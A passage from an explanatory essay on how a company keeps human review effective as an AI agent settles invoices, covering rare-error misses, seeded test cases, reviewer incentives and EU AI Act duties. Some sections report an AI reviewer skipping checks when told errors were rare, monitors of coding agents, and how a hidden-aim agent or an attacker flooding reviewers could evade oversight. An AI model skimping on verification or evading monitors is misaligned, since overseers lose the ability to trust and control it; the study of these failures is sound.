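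Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar pattern in a test where US airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners found a larger share of them. The improvement carried over to the fifth set.

By contrast, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses at low prevalence among radiologists or novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Since novices' misses didn't rise either, the result doesn't show that expertise protects against the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices across the studies they combined. An experienced accounts reviewer will probably miss fewer errors than a beginner, but there is little reason to expect that reviewer's threshold to stay the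 same when errors become rare.

How often each kind of error appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, a reviewer who finds a missing discount every week may be no less likely to overlook a changed bank account.

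### Why a majority vote can make things worse

Having several people check each case and going with the majority can lead to more misses when the cases they are looking for are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using data from an earlier laboratory experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. With majority voting, the miss rate rose further as the number of voters increased from one to seven.

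To see why, suppose that each of three reviewers has the same chance p of recognising a bad invoice, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three recognise it or exactly two do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If reviewers make mistakes independently, a majority vote catches more errors than a single reviewer when each reviewer catches more than half of them, and fewer when each catches less than half. For example, if each reviewer catches 70% of bad invoices, a majority of three catches 78%. If each catches 30%, a majority of three catches 22% and a majority of seven catches 13%.

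Real reviewers are not independent, because they all see the same stream of good invoices and raise their thresholds for objecting together. A better rule for rare errors is to take a second look whenever *any* reviewer objects. Three independent reviewers who each catch 48.9% of errors would then catch about 87% together. They would also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer questions 5% of good invoices, the three together would question about 14%.

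### What feedback teaches reviewers

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which makes the app. The task was again to sort blood cells, and 290 people took part. For a third of the images, participants learned the correct answer after each decision. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images in some versions of the experiment and in 50% in others. The remaining images came without feedback, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells in every version.

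When 20% of the cells shown with feedback were cancerous, participants missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the normal ones. When 50% were cancerous, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer to equal. Cancerous cells were just as rare as before among those judged without feedback, and only participants' experience of how often the answer was "yes" had changed.

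Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more in experiments that gave feedback after every decision than in those that gave none. They suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. An accounts system that shows "Correct" after each routine approval could therefore make reviewers less alert to errors. The invoice company would do better to give feedback on a set of past cases in which errors are common.

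Half of the DiagnosUs participants estimated how likely each cell was to be cancerous instead of answering yes or no. Epping and colleagues corrected these estimates with a formula that turns an estimate p into a new one, f:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

They chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. With α at 1 and β at 1.95, for instance, an estimate of 30% becomes 75%.

The results depended on where they applied the formula. In the version with 20% feedback, correcting each person's estimates separately raised individual misses to about 60%. Averages of nine people's corrected estimates were also too low. In one example, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Correcting the averages as well as the individual estimates reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Groups of nine who answered yes or no missed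 28%.

An accounts department can't have nine people review every invoice, but it can ask a reviewer how likely an invoice is to be wrong. If most past invoices rated "30% likely" were in fact wrong, the company should recheck new invoices that get that rating. The blood cell task was simple and visual, and most of the judges were amateurs, so the exact rates won't carry over.

### How long an alarm keeps people alert

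A visible mistake may make people more careful for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with basic to advanced Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the other two. One billing program with a silent defect, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

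Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

This is suggestive at best. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and some defects were much harder than others, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but they consider it inconclusive. Across all silent defects, the rates before and after a visible failure were almost the same, at 39% and 40%. The tasks were also short and the defects were planted, so the results may differ in a large project.

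The study gives stronger evidence that activity is a poor sign of attention. Participants checked more than the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, but in 23 of those the extra checks were only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, failed to recognise it in five of them, and resolved 28 defects in all. In 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a log showing that a reviewer opened every contract doesn't prove that the reviewer compared the right clause with the invoice.

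### How to plant a seeded case

If reviewers' attention fades within a few correct cases, a company can add *seeded cases*, each containing a known, planted error, to test whether reviewers catch it.

Becker and colleagues came closest to testing whether planting errors also improves detection of real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Each student did this once without help and once with 50 extra displays that gave feedback. For about half of the students, the extra displays all contained a planted T and were mixed randomly among the others. The rest saw the extra displays in a single block, and half of those displays contained a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts with the extra displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. In their eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised detection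 of real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students looked for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. If the invoice company plants only missing discounts, it should not expect its reviewers to find more forged bank details.

How many errors to seed depends on how common they should seem to reviewers. Adding 33 seeded invoices to a sample of 300 good ones makes 10% of what reviewers see bad. When Becker and colleagues scattered planted targets among other displays, they used more, so that at least a quarter of all displays contained a target. They did not test how few would be enough. Seeding 33 invoices a month also gives a rough measure of reviewers' attention. If reviewers catch 25 of them, the 95% range for their catch rate is about 59% to 87%. The company can use the catch rate to adjust the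 sample's error count for missed errors, though the rate is probably too high if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

A realistic seeded invoice is a copy of a real one with a single change. Someone might restore the full price on a discounted invoice, or change one digit of a bank account number. The supplier, contract and layout remain genuine, so the reviewer can find the error only by checking. The person who makes the changes should not be one of the reviewers, and should spread the changes across the kinds of error that would cost the most.

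The software should reveal the planted error right after the reviewer decides and show the line in the contract that exposes it. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, planted targets helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common. But a target that people miss can't have this effect unless they are told about it, so the researchers still recommend feedback. An immediate reveal also stops a reviewer who has caught the error from calling the supplier about it.

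Seeded invoices must never lead to a payment. The safest place for them is the monthly sample, because the company has already settled the real invoices there, so the reviewer's decision releases no money. If the company also seeds escalated cases, the payment software needs a list of the seeded invoices and must refuse to pay them, whatever the reviewer decides. The company should also use the list to keep seeded invoices out of the accounts and the error estimates, and to stop the system from turning a mistaken approval of one into a rule. At the end of each month, someone should check that every invoice on the list is closed.

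A company can make errors more common in the review queue without inventing any by shuffling flagged and randomly chosen invoices together, with no labels. In the earlier example of targeted review, about 10% of the invoices in this queue would be wrong, compared with 0.5% of the random ones. The company can still separate the results afterwards to estimate its error rate. Mixing the invoices will mostly help reviewers catch errors that resemble the flagged ones, so it is still worth seeding some errors of other kinds.

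### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used seeded cases for many years. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. Many countries require the system. Becker and colleagues explain that it is used mainly to train and monitor screeners. Those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

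Little public evidence exists on how well the system works. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted it, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have changed other things at the same time. Performance data are also classified, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect or find out which settings work best.

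*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. A second reader is already a strong safeguard, so this is a demanding comparison. A company that can afford two independent reviewers for its riskiest payments may not need test cases there. The prevalence effect may remain even with double checking, because studies disagree on whether a second searcher reduces it, as Becker and colleagues note.

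### What seeding costs

Seeding may lead reviewers to question more good invoices. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, and only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but it also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their letters were so easy to tell apart that false alarms were rare throughout, whereas invoices are more ambiguous.

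In a sampled review, extra false alarms are often worth accepting if reviewers also catch more errors. Suppose seeding moves Company B's reviewers from the last row of the table above to the middle one. They would question 5% of good invoices instead of 1%, which adds about 12 needless disputes a month, or six hours' work at half an hour each. They would also catch half of the bad invoices instead of a quarter, and the chance that a month's sample of 300 exposes the faulty discount rule would rise from about 78% to 95%. In a hospital, the extra false alarms would be much more serious, because each one means calling back a healthy patient.

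Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. If every seeded invoice has an odd reference number or arrives on a Monday, they can do well on the test while ignoring everything else. Copying real invoices reduces this risk. The company can also check for it by comparing how often reviewers catch seeded errors with how often they catch real errors of the same kind that later come to light through complaints or audits. A much higher catch rate for seeded errors suggests that they are too easy or too recognisable.

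The third drawback is that reviewers who discover secret tests may feel that the company is trying to catch them out, and trust it less. Telling them in advance that some invoices are tests, and roughly how many, removes the deception. It should not weaken the method, which works by making people expect errors. Keeping individual results out of performance reviews also helps, although airports include them.

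False feedback is harder to defend. In some experiments, researchers told people they had missed targets that didn't exist, and those people then found more real ones. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people say "yes" too readily. If reviewers found out that their company had lied to them in this way, they would also distrust its honest feedback on seeded cases.

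### AI reviewers that check less

An AI reviewer may check less when it has reason to think errors are rare, even though it doesn't get bored. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 review one-page financial briefs drafted by a smaller model. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and some had one planted error. The reviewer could look up each figure in the filings. It was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error would waste 10 hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% (27/600) of the drafts were wrong.

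When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer behaved much as this calculation predicts. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, the reviewer checked every figure in about half of the reviews, and at 10% or higher, in all of them. The reviewer hardly ever checked just a few figures, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

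The model reviewing the drafts missed errors when its instructions understated how common they were. In 40 reviews where 30% of the drafts had an error but the instructions said 3%, the model made no lookups in 29, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the correct rate, the model always checked and no wrong figures got through. It missed errors because it didn't look for them, since it corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that instruction, the model wrote that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

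The model read a number and acted on the costs in its instructions. This differs from the prevalence effect in humans, who shift their threshold through experience, often without meaning to. Lijo tested one model and notes that the experiment can't show whether an AI reviewer misses more errors when they are actually rare.

The lesson is easier to apply to AI reviewers than to people. The invoice company should not tell its AI reviewer that only 0.04% of cases now need a person, because that figure is not an error rate and hearing it would discourage checking. The company can also require certain lookups on every invoice the reviewer gets, whatever the expected error rate. When Lijo's instructions gave no information about the drafting model, the reviewer checked every figure in all 20 briefs. It found nothing to correct, and drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the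 stronger model write the briefs alone.

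## Deciding how much human review to keep

Samples, expiry dates, practice and seeded cases all take staff time, so a manager may ask whether people catch enough errors to justify that time. If an AI reviewer catches more errors for less money, the company could let human review fade.

### The case for letting review fade

Anthropic's trial with paid testers is the clearest evidence for this view. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 planted dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). The share the testers stopped fell as a session went on, while the AI reviewer's stayed level. Fatigue explains only part of the gap, because even at the start of a session the testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

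The published counts also show how little the testers would have added to the AI reviewer:

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra dangerous command they stopped. At five seconds per prompt, that is about 240 hours of work.

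OpenAI's tests of its own AI reviewer support the same conclusion. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught 90.3% of dangerous cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of those involving three kinds of attack that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. When such attacks also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the share caught fell to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer rated the missed cases as not serious enough to block. On a hard set of monitoring tests, the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the runs. Most of these cases were synthetic, and the figures date from April 2026.

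Human help can add little even when people are paying attention. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave uncertain cases to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists who did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them.

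But the Anthropic trial did not test the kind of review the invoice company needs. The testers had nothing at stake and judged frequent prompts while doing other work. In a sampled review, a person has time set aside, sees the contract and decides before learning what the agent did. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas Company B's payments look normal until someone reads the contract.

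The trial therefore gives good reason to stop asking people to approve routine commands, but little reason to stop sampling. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers rely on.

### What people can add

One argument for keeping human reviewers is that an AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. OpenAI's reviewer is itself a separate Codex agent. Suppose the invoice company's agent makes 100 errors and an AI reviewer normally catches 89% of them. If the reviewer misreads the invoices behind 50 of those errors the same way the agent did, it misses all 50 and catches about 44 of the rest. About 56 errors then get through instead of 11.

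The 50% figure is invented, and the trial shows that people can share blind spots with an AI too. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the AI reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed (six of 116), probably because some commands looked harmless to both. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have stopped about 16 of the allowed commands.

A human reviewer adds most by using information that the AI lacks. For example, a reviewer who phones a supplier may discover that a change of bank details is false even though it looks genuine on paper. A reviewer who sees only the same invoice and outdated rule as the AI may add nothing, and an AI reviewer with access to the contracts might do better.

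Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewer sees an action only when the agent asks to leave its sandbox. An agent hiding its aims could make a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox without any review. A person reviewing the same requests would have the same problem, so the remedy is to monitor more of what the agent does.

Someone also has to be able to change the rules. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes how the UK exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised the regulator but had no power to change how it used the algorithm. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that people in such positions can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they could not have prevented. They recommend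 giving overseers authority, time, training and expertise along with responsibility.

This argument doesn't require anyone to review every case. One person who can switch off the discount rule does more good than ten who can only approve invoices. But someone still has to review some of the cases the rule decides, or that person won't learn that the rule is wrong.

A third reason applies when the people affected may be owed a human decision. Someone who loses a welfare benefit has a stronger claim to one than a company disputing a freight charge. Sampling doesn't meet that claim, because most people's cases are never in the sample, and a hurried approval doesn't meet it either. The EDPS notes that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts the system's answer mainly because the system produced it. When a human decision may be owed, the organisation should have a person make it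 before it takes effect, or at least offer an appeal to someone who can look at the case afresh and reverse the decision.

### When more escalation causes more harm

A company that values human judgement can still send too many cases to human reviewers. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations accumulate. The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, which Turan labelled as safe, needing approval or unacceptable. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest.

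The reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far, the chance is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity C of 25, for example, it is 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65. Escalating too few actions lets the guard's mistakes through, while escalating too many wears out the reviewer. The harm is therefore U-shaped, with its lowest point somewhere in the middle:

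| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions allowed at that rate | Dangerous actions allowed if everything is escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The invoice company should not aim for 64%. Turan chose mostly hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions should not have gone ahead without approval. The guard was also poor at telling those actions from the rest. With a better guard and mostly harmless cases, the best rate could be far lower.

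Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, so the U shape follows from the assumption. The model also leaves out skill lost through disuse. A reviewer who sees one case a month is perfectly reliable in the simulation, so the model can't represent the invoice company's problem in month six. If escalations were the reviewers' only practice, adding skill loss would make very low escalation rates look worse.

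Turan also shows how an attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue. In the simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalates 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. A thief could send the invoice company dozens of odd but harmless invoices before a fraudulent one. A daily limit on each reviewer's cases would help, as long as invoices over the limit wait unpaid.

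Turan limits the argument to judgements with no objective answer. When the correct answer eventually becomes known, the company can measure people and the AI against it and use whichever is better. Most invoices fall into this second group, because a contract usually settles the correct amount.

### When better AI calls for more practice

*The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model that does include lost skill. It assumes that people learn when they deal with an AI failure and lose skill when they leave work to the AI. Let h be the share of work in which people stay engaged, π the AI's failure rate, φ the skill gained from a failure and γ the skill lost when people are not engaged. Skill doesn't decline as long as φπh is at least γ(1 − h), so the minimum share is

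h = γ/(φπ + γ)

If φ is ten times γ, people need to stay engaged in 50% of the work when the AI fails 10% of the time, but in 91% when it fails 1% of the time, because better AI gives them fewer failures to learn from. *The Institutional Window* puts the share above nine cases in ten for radiologists who want to keep their ability to read scans unaided.

Few companies could afford that, but the result depends on how much people learn from cases the AI got right. If they learn half as much from a correct case as from a failure, the two shares in the example drop to 15% and 17%. The required share still rises as the AI improves, but hardly enough to matter.

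How people review may therefore matter more than how many cases they see. Reviewers probably learn more from a correct invoice by deciding it themselves than by glancing at the agent's answer. Seeing that answer can also mislead them. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists judged 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. *The Institutional Window* cites the same study, in which correct ratings by inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

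### Paying people to stay alert

Reviewers can also stop checking because they no longer gain much from it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human–AI contracting paradox. An employer can't see how carefully someone checks, so it rewards accurate results. But if the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who checks nothing gets nearly the same reward as one who checks everything.

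A simple version shows how the cost rises. Suppose that a careful check always catches an error, and that reviewers want at least $2 for the effort. The company pays a bonus R for each invoice that ends up correct. If a share p of the agent's decisions is wrong, checking raises a reviewer's expected bonus by pR, so the company has to offer at least

R = $2/p

The bonus is $20 an invoice at an error rate of 10% and $200 at 1%. At the lower rate, the company would pay the bonus on nearly every invoice, which comes to about $60,000 a month for a monthly sample of 300.

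*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If payment rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. Even with more complicated formulas, the cost grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer, as long as payment depends only on accuracy.

Their remedy is to pay reviewers for catching planted errors. If a share ρ of the invoices contains a planted error, and the company pays a bonus b for each one a reviewer corrects, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer when ρb is at least $2. This incentive doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. With 40 planted errors among 340 invoices, ρ is about 12% and the minimum bonus is $17. Even if reviewers catch every planted error, the company pays only $680 a month. It should pay only for the right correction,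 because otherwise reviewers could earn the bonus by rejecting everything.

Real reviewers also care about doing their job well, but the model represents this only as the amount of pay needed to get them to make an effort. Bonuses could also deepen any distrust that seeded cases cause, because the tests would affect reviewers' pay. A shared team bonus might cause less resentment but would weaken each person's incentive. Before paying anyone extra, the company could protect time for reviews and make contracts easier to find, so that checking takes less effort.

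Wharton says companies may respond to the paradox by delaying the use of better AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It suggests that a better option is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If reviewers know that the agent misreads 20% of amended contracts, checking an invoice that depends on one is worth the effort, even if the overall error rate is 1%.

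### What companies and governments have decided

In 2026, Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argued against relying on people to approve what agents do, according to the technology news site The Next Web. Brandwine draws on the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and it gradually becomes normal. For example, nurses in an emergency room respond to every alarm on their first day. After weeks of false alarms they respond less reliably, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to become less reliable in the same way.

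Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. The person who deployed it remains responsible for an outage it causes, even if they didn't approve each step. This gives people a reason to deploy agents carefully, but it doesn't help them detect when something has gone wrong. Without enough information and control, they could end up in the position Passi and Singh describe.

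Amazon has also added human review after failures. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes several serious outages of Amazon's retail website in one week, including one that lasted six hours. Internal documents mentioned a trend of incidents involving changes made with AI. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that in it an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. The company then required senior engineers to do additional reviews of AI-assisted changes. This is consistent with Brandwine's argument, because a senior engineer who reviews selected changes may know that the wiki is out of date.

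Normalisation of deviance is also a danger when a company cuts review. If the invoice company reduces its sample from 300 to 200 and nothing bad seems to happen, reducing it to 100 will feel safe, even though a smaller sample finds fewer errors.

Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on AI safety priorities favour relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. They advise developers to base each increase in autonomy on performance data instead of fixing the level in advance. Singapore's governance framework calls for human approval at points such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour.

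Reducing human review is sensible as long as the evidence of an agent's reliability comes from checking its results. A falling escalation rate would not count as evidence, and neither would a year without complaints. Good results are also weak evidence of how an agent will perform under a new tax law.

The EU's AI Act leaves similar room for judgement. Its *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it.

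The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of organisations that use such systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system makes or assists decisions about people in the areas the Act lists as high-risk, the organisation must tell those people that it is being used.

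Neither article sets a share of cases that people must review. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU has postponed these duties, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying suppliers' invoices is not among the listed areas, so the invoice company probably has no duties under these two articles. It could still use them as a checklist, though six months of logs would be too short for rules that last twelve months.

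### A monthly budget for the invoice company

By the time its rules have settled down, the invoice company might plan for the following work each month:

| Work | Invoices | Minutes each | Hours | What the company could miss without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New escalations | 4 | 30 | 2 | Invoices that no rule covers |
| Re-approvals | 80 | 30 | 40 | Rarely used rules that are out of date |
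| Sampled review | 300 | 10 | 50 | Errors that nobody thought to look for |
| Seeded cases | 40 | 10 | 7 | Reviewers who no longer notice errors |
| Total | 424 | | 99 | |

The total is about 4% of the 10,000 invoices. Only the first 84 delay a payment, because the company has already settled the sampled invoices and the seeded ones are tests. The times are guesses, and preparing seeded cases and resolving disputes would take more time. Even so, 99 hours is less than a third of the 321 hours that the first month's 642 escalations would take at half an hour each.

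At $40 an hour, the reviews cost about $4,000 a month. Company B loses about $9,900 a month by missing 198 discounts of $50 each, so finding that fault one month sooner would pay for more than two months of review. Company A has only two bad invoices a month and may never recover the cost, but neither company can tell which position it is in without checking.

The 4% rate won't suit every company, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many cases people check, not on how many there are in total. If the company had 100,000 invoices a month and the same thousand or so rules, it could do nearly the same amount of review, about 0.4% of its volume. A company with 1,000 invoices would have to check 30% of them to get a sample of 300.

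If money is short, the company could halve the sample to 150 invoices and save 25 hours. Reviewers would still have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of Company B's bad invoices in a month if they caught every error, and a 78% chance if they caught half. The smaller sample would be much worse at finding faults that affect only 20 invoices. Cutting the seeded cases would save just seven hours and leave the company unsure how to interpret a sample in which reviewers found no errors.

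### When to cut review

Before cutting any review, the company should write down how much error it can accept. Suppose it can tolerate $2,000 a month in bad payments and a typical error costs $50. That allows 40 bad invoices a month, or 0.4%. By the 3/n rule, supporting that limit requires 3/0.004, or 750, randomly chosen invoices in which reviewers find no errors. Collecting that many takes two and a half months, or five months' worth of samples if seeded cases show that reviewers catch only half of the errors.

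The calculation works only if conditions stay much the same, so the company should restart the count after a new AI model, a change in the law or a major change to the rules. It should also do a separate calculation for each group of invoices with very different risks. Twelve machine repair invoices a year are too few to show that errors costing $20,000 each are rare enough, so a person should keep checking every one of those invoices.

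Even if the result is good, the company should reduce review only gradually. It could reduce the sample for office supplies first and keep the rest as it is. Like any other rule, the decision should have an owner, a record of the evidence and an expiry date, so that someone has to justify the lower level of review again after a year.

### When to stop a review altogether

A company can end an approval step that catches almost nothing. To test a step, it can give human reviewers and the AI reviewer the same cases with planted errors and count the errors that only the humans catch. If the count is close to the six extra catches in Anthropic's trial, the reviewers' time is better spent checking a sample of cases. The company also has to weigh each error by its cost, since preventing one fraud could save enough to pay for months of review.

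Dedicated review of a rule can also end if checking it costs more than its errors could. The errors should be easy to reverse, nobody affected should be owed a human decision, and something other than the reviewers, such as a fixed annual budget for office paper, should limit the damage. Invoices covered by the rule should still be in the random sample, because they may not be as harmless as assumed.

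Stopping *all* human review is much harder to justify. The company would lose its independent estimate of the error rate and the evidence it needs to decide whether to resume review. An AI reviewer could check every invoice, but someone would still have to test that reviewer on cases with known answers.

### When to bring review back

The company should choose the triggers for restoring review before it makes any cuts, while nobody has an interest in explaining away a bad month:

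| Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Four or more errors in a month's sample of 300 | A person checks every invoice under the affected rules before payment |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the seeded errors | A second person checks the sample, and the company makes no further cuts |
| The company changes its AI model or accounting software | Staff test it on old unclear invoices and enlarge the next sample |
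| A relevant law, contract or price changes | The affected rules expire at once |
| Escalations fall well below 84 a month for no known reason | Staff check whether expired rules are still settling invoices |

A single error in the sample should still lead the owner to correct the rule. Four errors is the threshold for restoring full review. If 0.4% of invoices are bad, which is the most the company accepts, reviewers who catch every error will find four or more in only about 3% of months. At Company B's error rate of 2%, they will find that many in about 85% of months. If they catch only half of the errors, that 85% falls to 35%, so the company needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch before it relies on the threshold.

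Restoring human review requires staff as well as a written plan. Checking all 900 courier invoices before payment would take 150 hours a month at ten minutes each, which is more than the normal budget. The company therefore needs a list of staff who have kept up their skills and can leave other work. If there aren't enough of them, the agent should hold the affected payments until someone can check them.

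The extra review can end once the owner has corrected the rule and a new sample meets the original limit. That sample should exclude invoices from before the correction, because they were settled under the old rule.
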